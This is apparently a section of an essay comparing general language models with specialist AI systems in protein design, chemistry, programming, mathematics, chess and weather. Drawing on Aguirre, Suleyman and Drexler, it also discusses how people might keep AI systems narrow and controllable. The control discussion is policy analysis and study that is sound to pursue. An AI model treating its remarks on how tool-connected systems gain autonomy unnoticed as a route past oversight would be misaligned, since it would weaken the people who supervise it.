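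The choice of tool matters a great deal, and research papers are a poor substitute for the database itself. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 passages from the scientific literature and tested them on the kind of database questions that Gao and colleagues used. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points for one model and 1.3 for the other. The scores with and without the passages came from slightly different sets of questions, so the drops may mean little, but the passages clearly didn't help.

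Looking up a fact is also much easier than using a specialist program to make something new. Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of work in *VibeProteinBench*. They asked models in ordinary language to recognise properties of proteins, improve existing proteins and design new ones. An answer passed only if it met every criterion for its task.

| Pass rate without tools → with tools | Recognising | Improving | Designing |
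|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6% → 84.7% | 56.7% → 60.0% | 7.6% → 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0% → 82.3% | 38.3% → 45.0% | 14.8% → 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8% → 84.8% | 40.0% → 55.0% | 11.4% → 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.7% → 74.0% | 40.0% → 56.7% | 5.7% → 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.1% → 76.2% | 45.0% → 65.0% | 5.7% → 6.2% |

Tools raised every score, but the best system still failed more than three-quarters of the design tasks. BoltzGen, a specialist program that designs proteins to attach to a given target, passed 36.7% of the tasks of that kind. Seo and colleagues report that it beat all their language-model baselines on those tasks. The scores are based on computer predictions of whether a protein would fold and work, so a pass doesn't mean that anyone has made the protein.

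Three specialist programs that generate proteins from short descriptions scored zero when asked to improve an existing protein, because they ignored the protein in the request and designed a new one. A general model can at least distinguish these two tasks, which is a large part of what it adds to a specialist.

General models can sometimes match the specialists by operating older software well. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), language models used Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling proteins. Their designs were about as close to the intended shapes as those of BoltzGen and another specialist, ProteinMPNN, and were closer for four of the eight shapes tested. The specialists' designs usually had higher confidence scores. The effort was unequal, because each attempt by the agent was a whole working session, while each attempt by a specialist was a single run.

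The most detailed comparison for chemistry is older. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave 29 tools to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools greatly improved results on specialised tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12% to 78% at predicting the product of a reaction, and from 0% to 42% at working out how to make a given molecule. On exam questions, the tools mostly lowered accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on school and college chemistry, although Claude improved on a set of college calculations. Newer models may well be less distracted by tools, but the experiment shows that adding them can make a model worse at something it could already do.

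Systems that propose research ideas offer less to measure. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, published in *Nature* in May (Google DeepMind, 2026), uses several Gemini agents to generate, debate and refine hypotheses. Hassabis reports that it independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. That is impressive, but we can't calculate a success rate from one case, and finding a hypothesis in decades of literature is a different skill from running a specialist program.

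### Where calls go wrong

Yu and colleagues had a chemist sort the failures of their GPT-4o agent by cause. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of 102 errors came from the tools, mostly because a prediction program returned a wrong answer. The agent had little trouble choosing the right program. On the exam questions, more than 90% of 64 errors were mistakes in the agent's reasoning, such as picking the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that planning, choosing tools and interpreting their output all at once makes a model lose track of the main problem.

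Choosing a tool gets harder when several programs could do the job. Some of the agents that Seo and colleagues tested gave the user's requirements to one design program, then submitted a protein from another program that had never received them. In 12.9% of runs, an agent redesigned the target protein instead of the protein meant to attach to it. The software ran as instructed, so no error message would have appeared.

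Training can probably reduce badly written inputs at low cost. *BioTool* (2026) collected 7,040 biomedical questions, each paired with the correct tool call, covering 124 tools. After training on them, a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote calls better than leading commercial models. However, the data cover only questions that need one call, and a model that writes single calls well may still plan a series of them badly.

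A model can also misread a correct output. One of Gao and colleagues' agents analysed a trial of the BCG vaccine and found an odds ratio of 1.53, which meant that vaccinated people tended to have more severe side effects. If the software compares the groups in the opposite order, the same result is 0.65. A model that gets the order wrong would report that the vaccine made side effects milder.

Confidence scores can lead to a similar mistake. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro designed a protein to attach to a target, predicted the shape of the protein alone, got a pLDDT confidence score of 86.2 and submitted the design. The score was good, but it only concerned whether the protein would fold, and the agent never checked whether it would attach to the target.

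AlphaFold returns the positions of atoms and some confidence scores, but it doesn't explain its predictions. If a biologist asks why part of a protein folds a certain way, the language model can write a fluent answer, but that answer comes from what it learned from text, not from AlphaFold's calculation. The explanation could therefore be wrong even when the structure is right.

An agent can still learn something about a program like this by changing its input. In the BLM case, a program predicted a very high risk of liver damage (0.99) for a molecule that blocks the protein. The agent then tried five similar molecules, and all scored about 0.99. This suggests the risk comes from the core the molecules share, so small changes at the edges won't fix it. Gao and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory, since the program could be making the same mistake on all six molecules.

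### The arithmetic of ten calls

The BLM case used 15 different tools, and small error rates add up quickly over that many steps. Suppose a question takes ten calls, each has a 95% chance of being right, the errors are independent and nobody checks anything. All ten calls are right with a probability of

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

so the chain fails about 40% of the time. With 15 calls it fails more often than it succeeds.

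Now add a check after each call. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct result, and leads the agent to repeat a failed call once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step is then right with a probability of

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and ten steps succeed about 89% of the time. The benefit depends on how good the check is:

| Errors the check catches | One step succeeds | Ten steps succeed |
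|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Checking every step is also much better than checking only at the end. With a perfect check on only the final answer and one chance to redo the whole chain, the agent succeeds 84% of the time, but it has to repeat all ten calls in 40% of cases. Checking every step adds half a call on average, plus the checks themselves.

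Real errors aren't independent, which can raise or lower the chain's success rate. If every step failed on the same 5% of questions, perhaps because those involve obscure proteins, the unchecked chain would succeed 95% of the time. If no two errors fell on the same question, it would succeed only 50% of the time. A model that checks its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so comparing a prediction with a laboratory measurement is usually a better check.

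It also matters whether an error is visible, because an agent has no reason to try again after a wrong answer that looks reasonable. In the Agent Rosetta experiment, at least 85% of the leading models' actions succeeded. At exactly 85%, ten actions in a row would all succeed only 20% of the time. If every failure produced an error message and the agent tried again once, that would rise to 80%.

Agents often skip checks they could easily make. Seo and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label what went wrong in their agents' runs, and found that 55.4% of runs ended with a protein the agent had never put through any structural check. More calls don't guarantee more checking. When Seo and colleagues stopped telling DeepSeek-V3.2 which parts of a protein to change, its typical number of calls rose from 5 to 14, but it gave no answer on 24 of 60 tasks, up from 8.

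### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that many separate programs could together supply general ability, so people might not need to build a single general agent. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how people make AI systems and what they use them for, and objects to picturing superintelligence as one rational mind pursuing a goal.

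A service in his sense does a particular task for someone. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. A service could be far better than any human at its task, as AlphaFold is, without having aims beyond that task.

In a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler argued that AI can automate the research and development that produces AI systems, because research and development is itself a set of tasks. Better AI then speeds up the creation of more AI services, until people can get a service for almost anything they want done. Each service is narrow, but the collection is general because it can keep adding to itself, so Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI.

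His model does include agents. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he described them as useful products that provide particular services, but not as central to the model. For instance, a company might buy an agent to manage its deliveries without that agent also running the research that produces the next generation of AI.

ToolUniverse contains a small version of what Drexler had in mind. One part of the platform takes a description of a missing tool, writes the software and tests it, and a person has to approve the result before it joins the library. But a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT still chooses the tools and combines the results. Drexler returned to the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after large language models arrived, and still treats general intelligence as a collective property of flexible systems of services.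 A language model could be one of those services, but it starts to look more like the single agent he wanted to avoid if it also sets the goals and works for weeks without reporting to anyone.

The main reply to Drexler is that unified agents may be more efficient and that customers may prefer them. Most valuable work crosses the boundaries between services, so somebody has to divide up the job, pass along the requirements and resolve contradictions between the results. A person who does this soon becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the system, so customers will pay for software to do it instead. Software that can coordinate almost any kind of work is close to being a general agent.

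On Gao and colleagues' two sets of biology questions, general agents with tools beat Biomni, an agent built specifically for biomedical research. Claude with tools scored 78.3% and 99.5%, compared with Biomni's 74.4% and 81.9%. Biomni's scores came from its developers' earlier report, though, so an older underlying model could explain part of the gap.

Yu and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest splitting the work among several agents, because one model may struggle to do everything at once. That would be closer to Drexler's picture, though the agents could all be copies of the same general model.

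The reply is convincing that there would be demand for a general coordinator, but less convincing about what kind of system it must be. A travel agent coordinates airlines and hotels for one trip and then stops. Software could coordinate a research project in the same way, with a budget and an end date, and so remain a service in Drexler's sense. Customers might still want a system that runs all the time and finds its own work, and the efficiency argument gives developers a reason to sell one.

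Even bounded services would pose serious risks. *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) raises the possibility that malicious people will misuse them. For example, someone planning to hurt others could use a protein-design service that stops exactly when its user wants it to.

### Keeping superhuman systems narrow on purpose

Some people think specialists should stay separate even if combining them would work better. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and proposes that developers avoid building them. Full AGI, as he defines it in the part of the essay titled *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, would have all three, because it would autonomously perform roughly all human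 intellectual tasks at or above expert level.

Leaving out any one of these properties gives people some control over the system. AlphaFold is extremely capable but can't make plans about anything outside its field. A knowledgeable chatbot that only answers questions relies on a person to act on its answers. An AI office assistant that works alone across many tasks, but no better than an average employee, should be easier for experts to supervise.

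Aguirre would still allow useful general AI. His alternative, which he calls "Tool AI", combines narrow systems with a general-purpose model of roughly average human ability, under guaranteed control. A modest language model could then call AlphaFold. Guaranteeing control is the difficult part, because the tests of scientific agents show that developers still struggle to make a model keep track of a user's requirements from one program to the next.

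Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed something similar in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He argues that nobody has a convincing way to control a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and that developers would have to control it permanently because it would keep changing. He wants Microsoft to build systems for particular problems, with limits on their autonomy, and thinks these will be easier to contain.

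His main example is medicine. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years, meaning expert-level performance across all of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in hospitals, which is a weaker standard than beating every human. His early evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases. He says doctors solve about 20% at most, but the comparison is loose because elsewhere in the essay he puts even experts in the low single digits on such cases.

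MAI-DxO is also an awkward example of a narrow system. The product is narrow, but it is an orchestrator, meaning it coordinates general-purpose language models to work on a medical problem. It stays in medicine because of restrictions that Microsoft adds and could later remove, whereas AlphaFold would stay in biology even without restrictions from Google.

Suleyman also plans an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, organise their lives and get things done. Such a companion seems hard to make domain-specific. People don't want one assistant for their tax return and another for their child's homework, and a company that insists on separate products may lose customers to a competitor that offers a single assistant.

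Suleyman acknowledges the commercial pressure. He writes that less safe systems may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments will have to solve together. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he told Semafor that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, but *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) presents the same announcement as the company's entry into a race, made possible by looser ties with OpenAI. Microsoft's promise to accept weaker products will be hardest to keep when a competitor's general model is clearly better.

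Tool use creates a more basic problem for both proposals. Connecting AlphaFold, which is narrow, to a language model that may be no better than an average professional on its own produces a general system with at least one superhuman skill. If that system also chooses its tools and decides what to do with the answers, as the agent in the BLM case did, it has some autonomy as well. Aguirre seems to recognise this in his table of examples, where he suggests that OpenAI's o3 might count as expert-level in some fields when it is "tooled and scaffolded", meaning connected to tools and to software that manages its work.

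Today's scientific agents are still a weak form of the combination Aguirre wants to avoid. They fail most protein design tasks, and being superhuman at predicting structures doesn't make an agent superhuman at biology. But there may be no obvious moment when someone builds the dangerous system, because each tool can be harmless by itself and connecting one more is a small change. Regulators would miss this if they classified models one at a time, so they would have to look at what a connected system can access and which actions it can take without a person's approval.

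## The view that general training overtakes the specialists

On this view, a general model with enough training and computing power will eventually do the specialist's job better, and people will stop using the specialist, so nobody needs to merge specialists with general models or connect the two.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The idea draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use a lot of computing have beaten methods built on human expertise by a wide margin throughout 70 years of AI research.

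Sutton explains this by the falling price of computing. During a typical research project, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what experts know. That works for a while and then stalls, partly because the added knowledge complicates the system and makes extra computing power harder to use. By then computing is much cheaper, and a simpler system that can use more of it performs better. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

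Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers of the time were trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching deeply. Go followed a similar pattern some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs did better in a US government competition in the 1970s than programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had favoured the approach that lost.

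He also argues, without relying on prices, that the world is endlessly complicated, so researchers can't write down everything a system should know about space, objects or other agents. He wants them to build in methods for discovering such things instead.

### What the lesson leaves open

Sutton uses "general" to describe methods, and some of the systems that best fit his lesson, such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero, are very narrow. The lesson helps explain why AlphaZero could beat a program full of human chess knowledge, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot will beat AlphaZero.

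That prediction also assumes that a model trained on everything uses computing power as efficiently in each field as a model trained on that field alone, or has so much more of it that the waste doesn't matter. This could be true, because a large company can spend far more on one general model than a chess team can spend on an engine, and skills learned in one field may help in another. But most of what a general model learns has nothing to do with chess.

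General methods need data as well as computing. A program can generate an unlimited supply of Go games, but the archive of measured protein structures grows only as fast as laboratories can add to it. Expert knowledge can stay useful for longer where data are scarce. In his comments on a reprint of Sutton's essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*) agrees that computing plus general methods keeps winning, but raises a similar question about the range of problems for which this holds. Sutton's examples can't settle that question, because he chose fields where the general method had already won.

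The essay gives no dates either. If a specialist system still leads, a defender can always reply that the long run hasn't arrived yet. The view can only be tested in particular fields, by comparing general and specialist systems on the same task.

### A contest strategy made by hand

The clearest comparison is in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set problems, and a computer grades the programs on hidden tests. The paper compares two successors to o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model. The first, o1-ioi, used a strategy that engineers had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no strategy designed for coding contests.

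OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on hard programming problems. In the contest, it worked in four steps:

1. The engineers split each problem into its subtasks, which earn points separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 per problem.)
2. The model also wrote random test inputs. The system put programs in the same group if they gave the same outputs on all of them.
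3. The system ranked the programs by their test results and by a scoring function it had learned. The engineers had tuned the penalties for failed tests and repeated submissions on problems from earlier Olympiads.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Like the students, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems. It scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written many good programs that the strategy did not select.

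OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing. o3 scored 396. During training, it had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors below it | Olympiad score with 50 submissions |
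|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% | – |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | – |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 93% | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% | 396 |

The ratings come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. They work much like chess ratings. If two competitors have ratings A and B, the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is about

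1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(B − A)/400</sup>)

The 510-point gap between o3 and o1-ioi means that o3 should finish ahead in about 95% of contests.

The results follow the pattern Sutton described. The hand-made strategy added 407 rating points, three times as many as the extra coding training, though 285 of those points came from a simple filter that rejected programs failing the published example tests. A few months later, a model with more training and no such strategy did much better.

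The comparison was not controlled, though. OpenAI used far more computing to train o3 than o1, and the version tested on the Olympiad problems also had newer training data. The paper doesn't report a score for o3 with the hand-made strategy, so the strategy might still have helped.

Generating many programs and choosing among them still mattered for o3's Codeforces rating, although a learned scoring function had replaced the engineers' rules for choosing. The function ranked 1,162 attempts at each problem, and the model could submit ten. On one fairly easy problem, only nine attempts were correct, so ten random choices would have included a correct one 8% of the time. With the ranking, o3 solved it on the fourth submission.

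The contest was also between two versions of a general language model. It shows that general training can replace expert engineering around such a model, a weaker result than a chatbot overtaking a system like Stockfish. Even in programming, the best people were ahead of o3. They solved over 85% of the problems, while o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active competitors.

The learned strategy had one clear advantage over the engineered one, which was that it worked outside contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 without any special strategy. Rules for splitting Olympiad problems into subtasks would have been useless there. (OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training.)

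### General models in mathematics

OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, in the same month as Gemini's, also came from a general method. Asher (2025), writing on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, noted that the model worked without internet access, code or Lean and had about as much time as the students. He added that OpenAI hadn't made clear how much computing the model used. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that o1 thought for seconds but the new model thought for hours. OpenAI therefore improved its results partly by using more computing for each answer, as Sutton would expect.

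The rise on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that benchmark, was even faster. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI changed the test between the two scores, correcting errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems probably lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

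FrontierMath tests models on short answers rather than the proofs mathematicians need. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems that required proofs. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

A proof that did pass expert review came in May. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. A straight line of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better, with about

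*n*<sup>1 + C/log log *n*</sup>

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, but any fixed δ above zero is enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

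Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no added software to search for proofs. The proof's main ideas came from algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to help with a question about points on a plane. This is good evidence that a general model can connect fields, though both fields are again branches of mathematics. OpenAI had tried its models on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say in its announcement how they scored on the rest.

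In August, OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. The model also translated each argument into Lean, which had been AlphaProof's speciality. Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, according to experts who spoke to Scientific American, which makes those results less original but not wrong.

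### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unnamed internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they claimed progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. These include claimed proofs of well-known conjectures, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

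Much of this work still needs checking. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it reflects only the errors found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some unchecked proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

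Some of the manuscripts are too badly written to check easily. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it.

Lean removes some of this doubt, but it only checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that both match the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

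On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model checked its proof in Lean a day after finding it. The outside reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and they warned that taking part did not mean they had certified the result. They had not given a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). OpenAI also claimed a major result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examines it.

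Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong, general models have probably gone well beyond what AlphaProof did at the 2024 Olympiad. The unit-distance proof alone is a harder kind of achievement. But nobody has published a direct comparison of the latest general and specialist systems, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its training to rule out help from specialist data.

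General models also haven't replaced every specialist system in mathematics. They have taken over much of the work of finding proofs, but they still rely on Lean, a narrow, hand-built program, to check those proofs.

### Chess and Go

Chess is the clearest case where the specialist still leads. In August 2025, Google conceded that Stockfish would beat every leading general model, but hoped that general models would eventually play better than any current program. It launched Game Arena, a contest platform, with Kaggle to track their progress. Chessdom reports that the models received only text, had no tools or help in avoiding illegal moves, and played more than 40 matches per pairing. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament, which included only language models.

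*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. The 13 models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the best general models of late 2026 may be stronger.

Chess ratings use the same formula as the Codeforces ratings, with a draw counting as half a point. It shows how much a given lead is worth:

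| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 36 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

We can't measure the gap between language models and Stockfish by subtracting published ratings, because each list has its own pool of players. An unofficial list of chess engines, *scct unofficial 5* (2026), gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3803 after 1,176 games, while Maia-1100's rating comes from people playing online. If the two scales matched, the rating formula would predict that an amateur at Maia's level earns about one point every six million games against Stockfish. This mainly shows that the formula is useless for gaps that large.

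Stockfish 17 is rated 3800 on the same list, and the three-point difference is smaller than the margin of error. Almost three-quarters of Stockfish 18's games ended in draws. By this measure the best engines are barely improving, which gives general models time to catch up.

Training a language model on a particular game greatly improves its play. ChessArena trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chess, and it came close to the performance of much larger reasoning models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* trained a language model on board games and added search, and the resulting system reached grandmaster level without calling an engine.

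Go shows a similar pattern. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2025) reports that ordinary language models struggled to reach even a beginner's level. The paper's own model, trained on expert Go data and then with reinforcement learning, played about as well as human professionals. That is impressive for a model that explains its moves in words, but dedicated Go programs passed human professionals in 2016.

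### Protein structures and weather

Learning has also beaten older methods in biology and weather forecasting, but through specialist systems, such as AlphaFold in biology. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of the measures tested.

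Both systems support Sutton's lesson about methods, and neither is a general-purpose model. Like AlphaFold, GraphCast has some knowledge of its field built in, because its network is designed for a globe. It has about 37 million parameters, less than one per cent as many as the small language model in ChessArena.

Little direct evidence shows how far general models are behind specialist ones, because researchers rarely run both on the same tests. Weather researchers mostly compare specialist models with each other and with physics simulations. For proteins, the nearest comparison is the test by Seo and colleagues in which BoltzGen did best, but that test covered designing proteins rather than predicting the shapes of existing ones.

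### What separates the two groups

General models have done best on problems that people can write down as text and whose answers a program can check. Several other features differ between the fields as well:

| Field | Can the model work in text? | Can a program check the answer? | Commercial reason to train a general model | Leader when last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | Yes | Yes | Strong | General models |
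| Mathematics | Yes | Partly | Strong | General models |
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Weak | Specialists |
| Protein structure | Possible but awkward | Only against measured structures | Weak while AlphaFold is free | Specialists |
| Weather | No, too many numbers | Yes, against later observations | Weak | Specialists |

A general model would need a form of output other than text to compete in weather forecasting, because a forecast contains too many numbers to write out in time. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at about a million points, with 227 values at each, or roughly 235 million numbers for a single moment. A chatbot that wrote 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to produce them. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps has 40 such moments, so the whole forecast would take about three years.

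Proteins don't have this problem. BLM, the DNA-repair protein from the drug example, has 1,417 amino acids. Giving the position of one atom in each takes 4,251 numbers, which the same chatbot could write in under a minute. Working out the correct numbers is the hard part for any system, because the supply of measured structures is limited. A general model may be trainable to do it, but a company has little reason to pay for that when it can connect its model to AlphaFold.

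Chess is a difficult case for the idea that text and checkable answers are enough. It has both, as well as unlimited practice games, yet general models are far worse at chess than at mathematics.

Speed explains part of this, because a language model that reasons in words examines far fewer positions a second than Stockfish, or even AlphaZero. However, the small transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations reached grandmaster level in fast games with no search. So slow reasoning may explain why language models can't match Stockfish, but not why they lose to amateurs.

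The simplest explanation for such weak play is that companies haven't tried very hard. Customers pay for code, and mathematics is useful for training and demonstrating reasoning. A chatbot that plays excellent chess would impress some people, but anyone who wants strong moves can download Stockfish for free. In the table, commercial interest predicts the leader in every row, better than whether the task uses text or has checkable answers, though with only five rows that could be a coincidence. Because companies have had little reason to work on chess, the specialists' lead there is weak evidence of a permanent limit on general models.

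### Telling "cannot" from "has not been trained to"

To separate these explanations, a developer would train a general model on the specialist's task with steadily more computing and record how its performance changes. For chess, the developer would make several versions of one general model, each with twice as much chess training as the last. Every version would play without tools and with the same time per move. The developer would also train a chess-only network with the same amounts of computing, to show how well a model can play when it doesn't have to do anything else.

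If the general model's rating kept rising and approached Stockfish's, its earlier weakness would have been due to too little training. If it levelled off several hundred points below Stockfish while the chess-only network kept improving, then generality itself would be weakening its play, at least in that design. If both levelled off at the same point, the likely cause of the remaining gap would be the type of network or the lack of fast search.

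ChessArena's small model and the Go experiment each provide one or two points on such a curve. They suggest that lack of training explains the beginner-level play, but they don't show where the curve ends.

The choice of opponents also matters. If a general model loses 40 games in a row to Stockfish, and each game is treated as a win or a loss, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the gap is more than about 440 points. Even 1,000 straight losses would show only that it is more than about 1,000. Testers would learn much more from matches against weaker opponents that the model sometimes beats, with a chain of overlapping matches linking those opponents to Stockfish.

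For proteins and weather, the same experiment would need answers that the model couldn't have seen in training. CASP's blind tests already provide these for proteins, and researchers can check a model's forecast for next week against the weather that follows.

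## The view that narrow success is not a step to general intelligence

Some critics argue that a program's superhuman skill at Go is no evidence that general intelligence is any closer. People who expect general systems to take over specialist skills usually disagree, and count AlphaGo and AlphaFold as progress towards general AI.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that computer programs have been inching along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to calling the first monkey to climb a tree a step towards the Moon landing. The monkey does get closer to the Moon, but it can't get much closer by climbing.

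The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument a year before ChatGPT. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives three examples of systems that people had hailed as first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People count success at one task as progress towards general intelligence because they assume that both lie on a single line.
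2. A system can succeed at one task by methods that are no use for anything else.
3. General intelligence also needs common sense, which a system can lack and still do very well at narrow tasks.
4. So success at one task doesn't show progress towards general intelligence.

For the second premise, Mitchell points to language tests named after skills such as "reading comprehension". The tests covered only limited versions of those skills, and on many of them a machine could find the right answer from statistical patterns in the questions. When machines beat people on several of these tests, headlines announced that computers read better than humans.

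The third premise comes from the history of expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that were popular in the 1980s. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts who wrote the rules had relied on common sense without noticing, and so never wrote it down.

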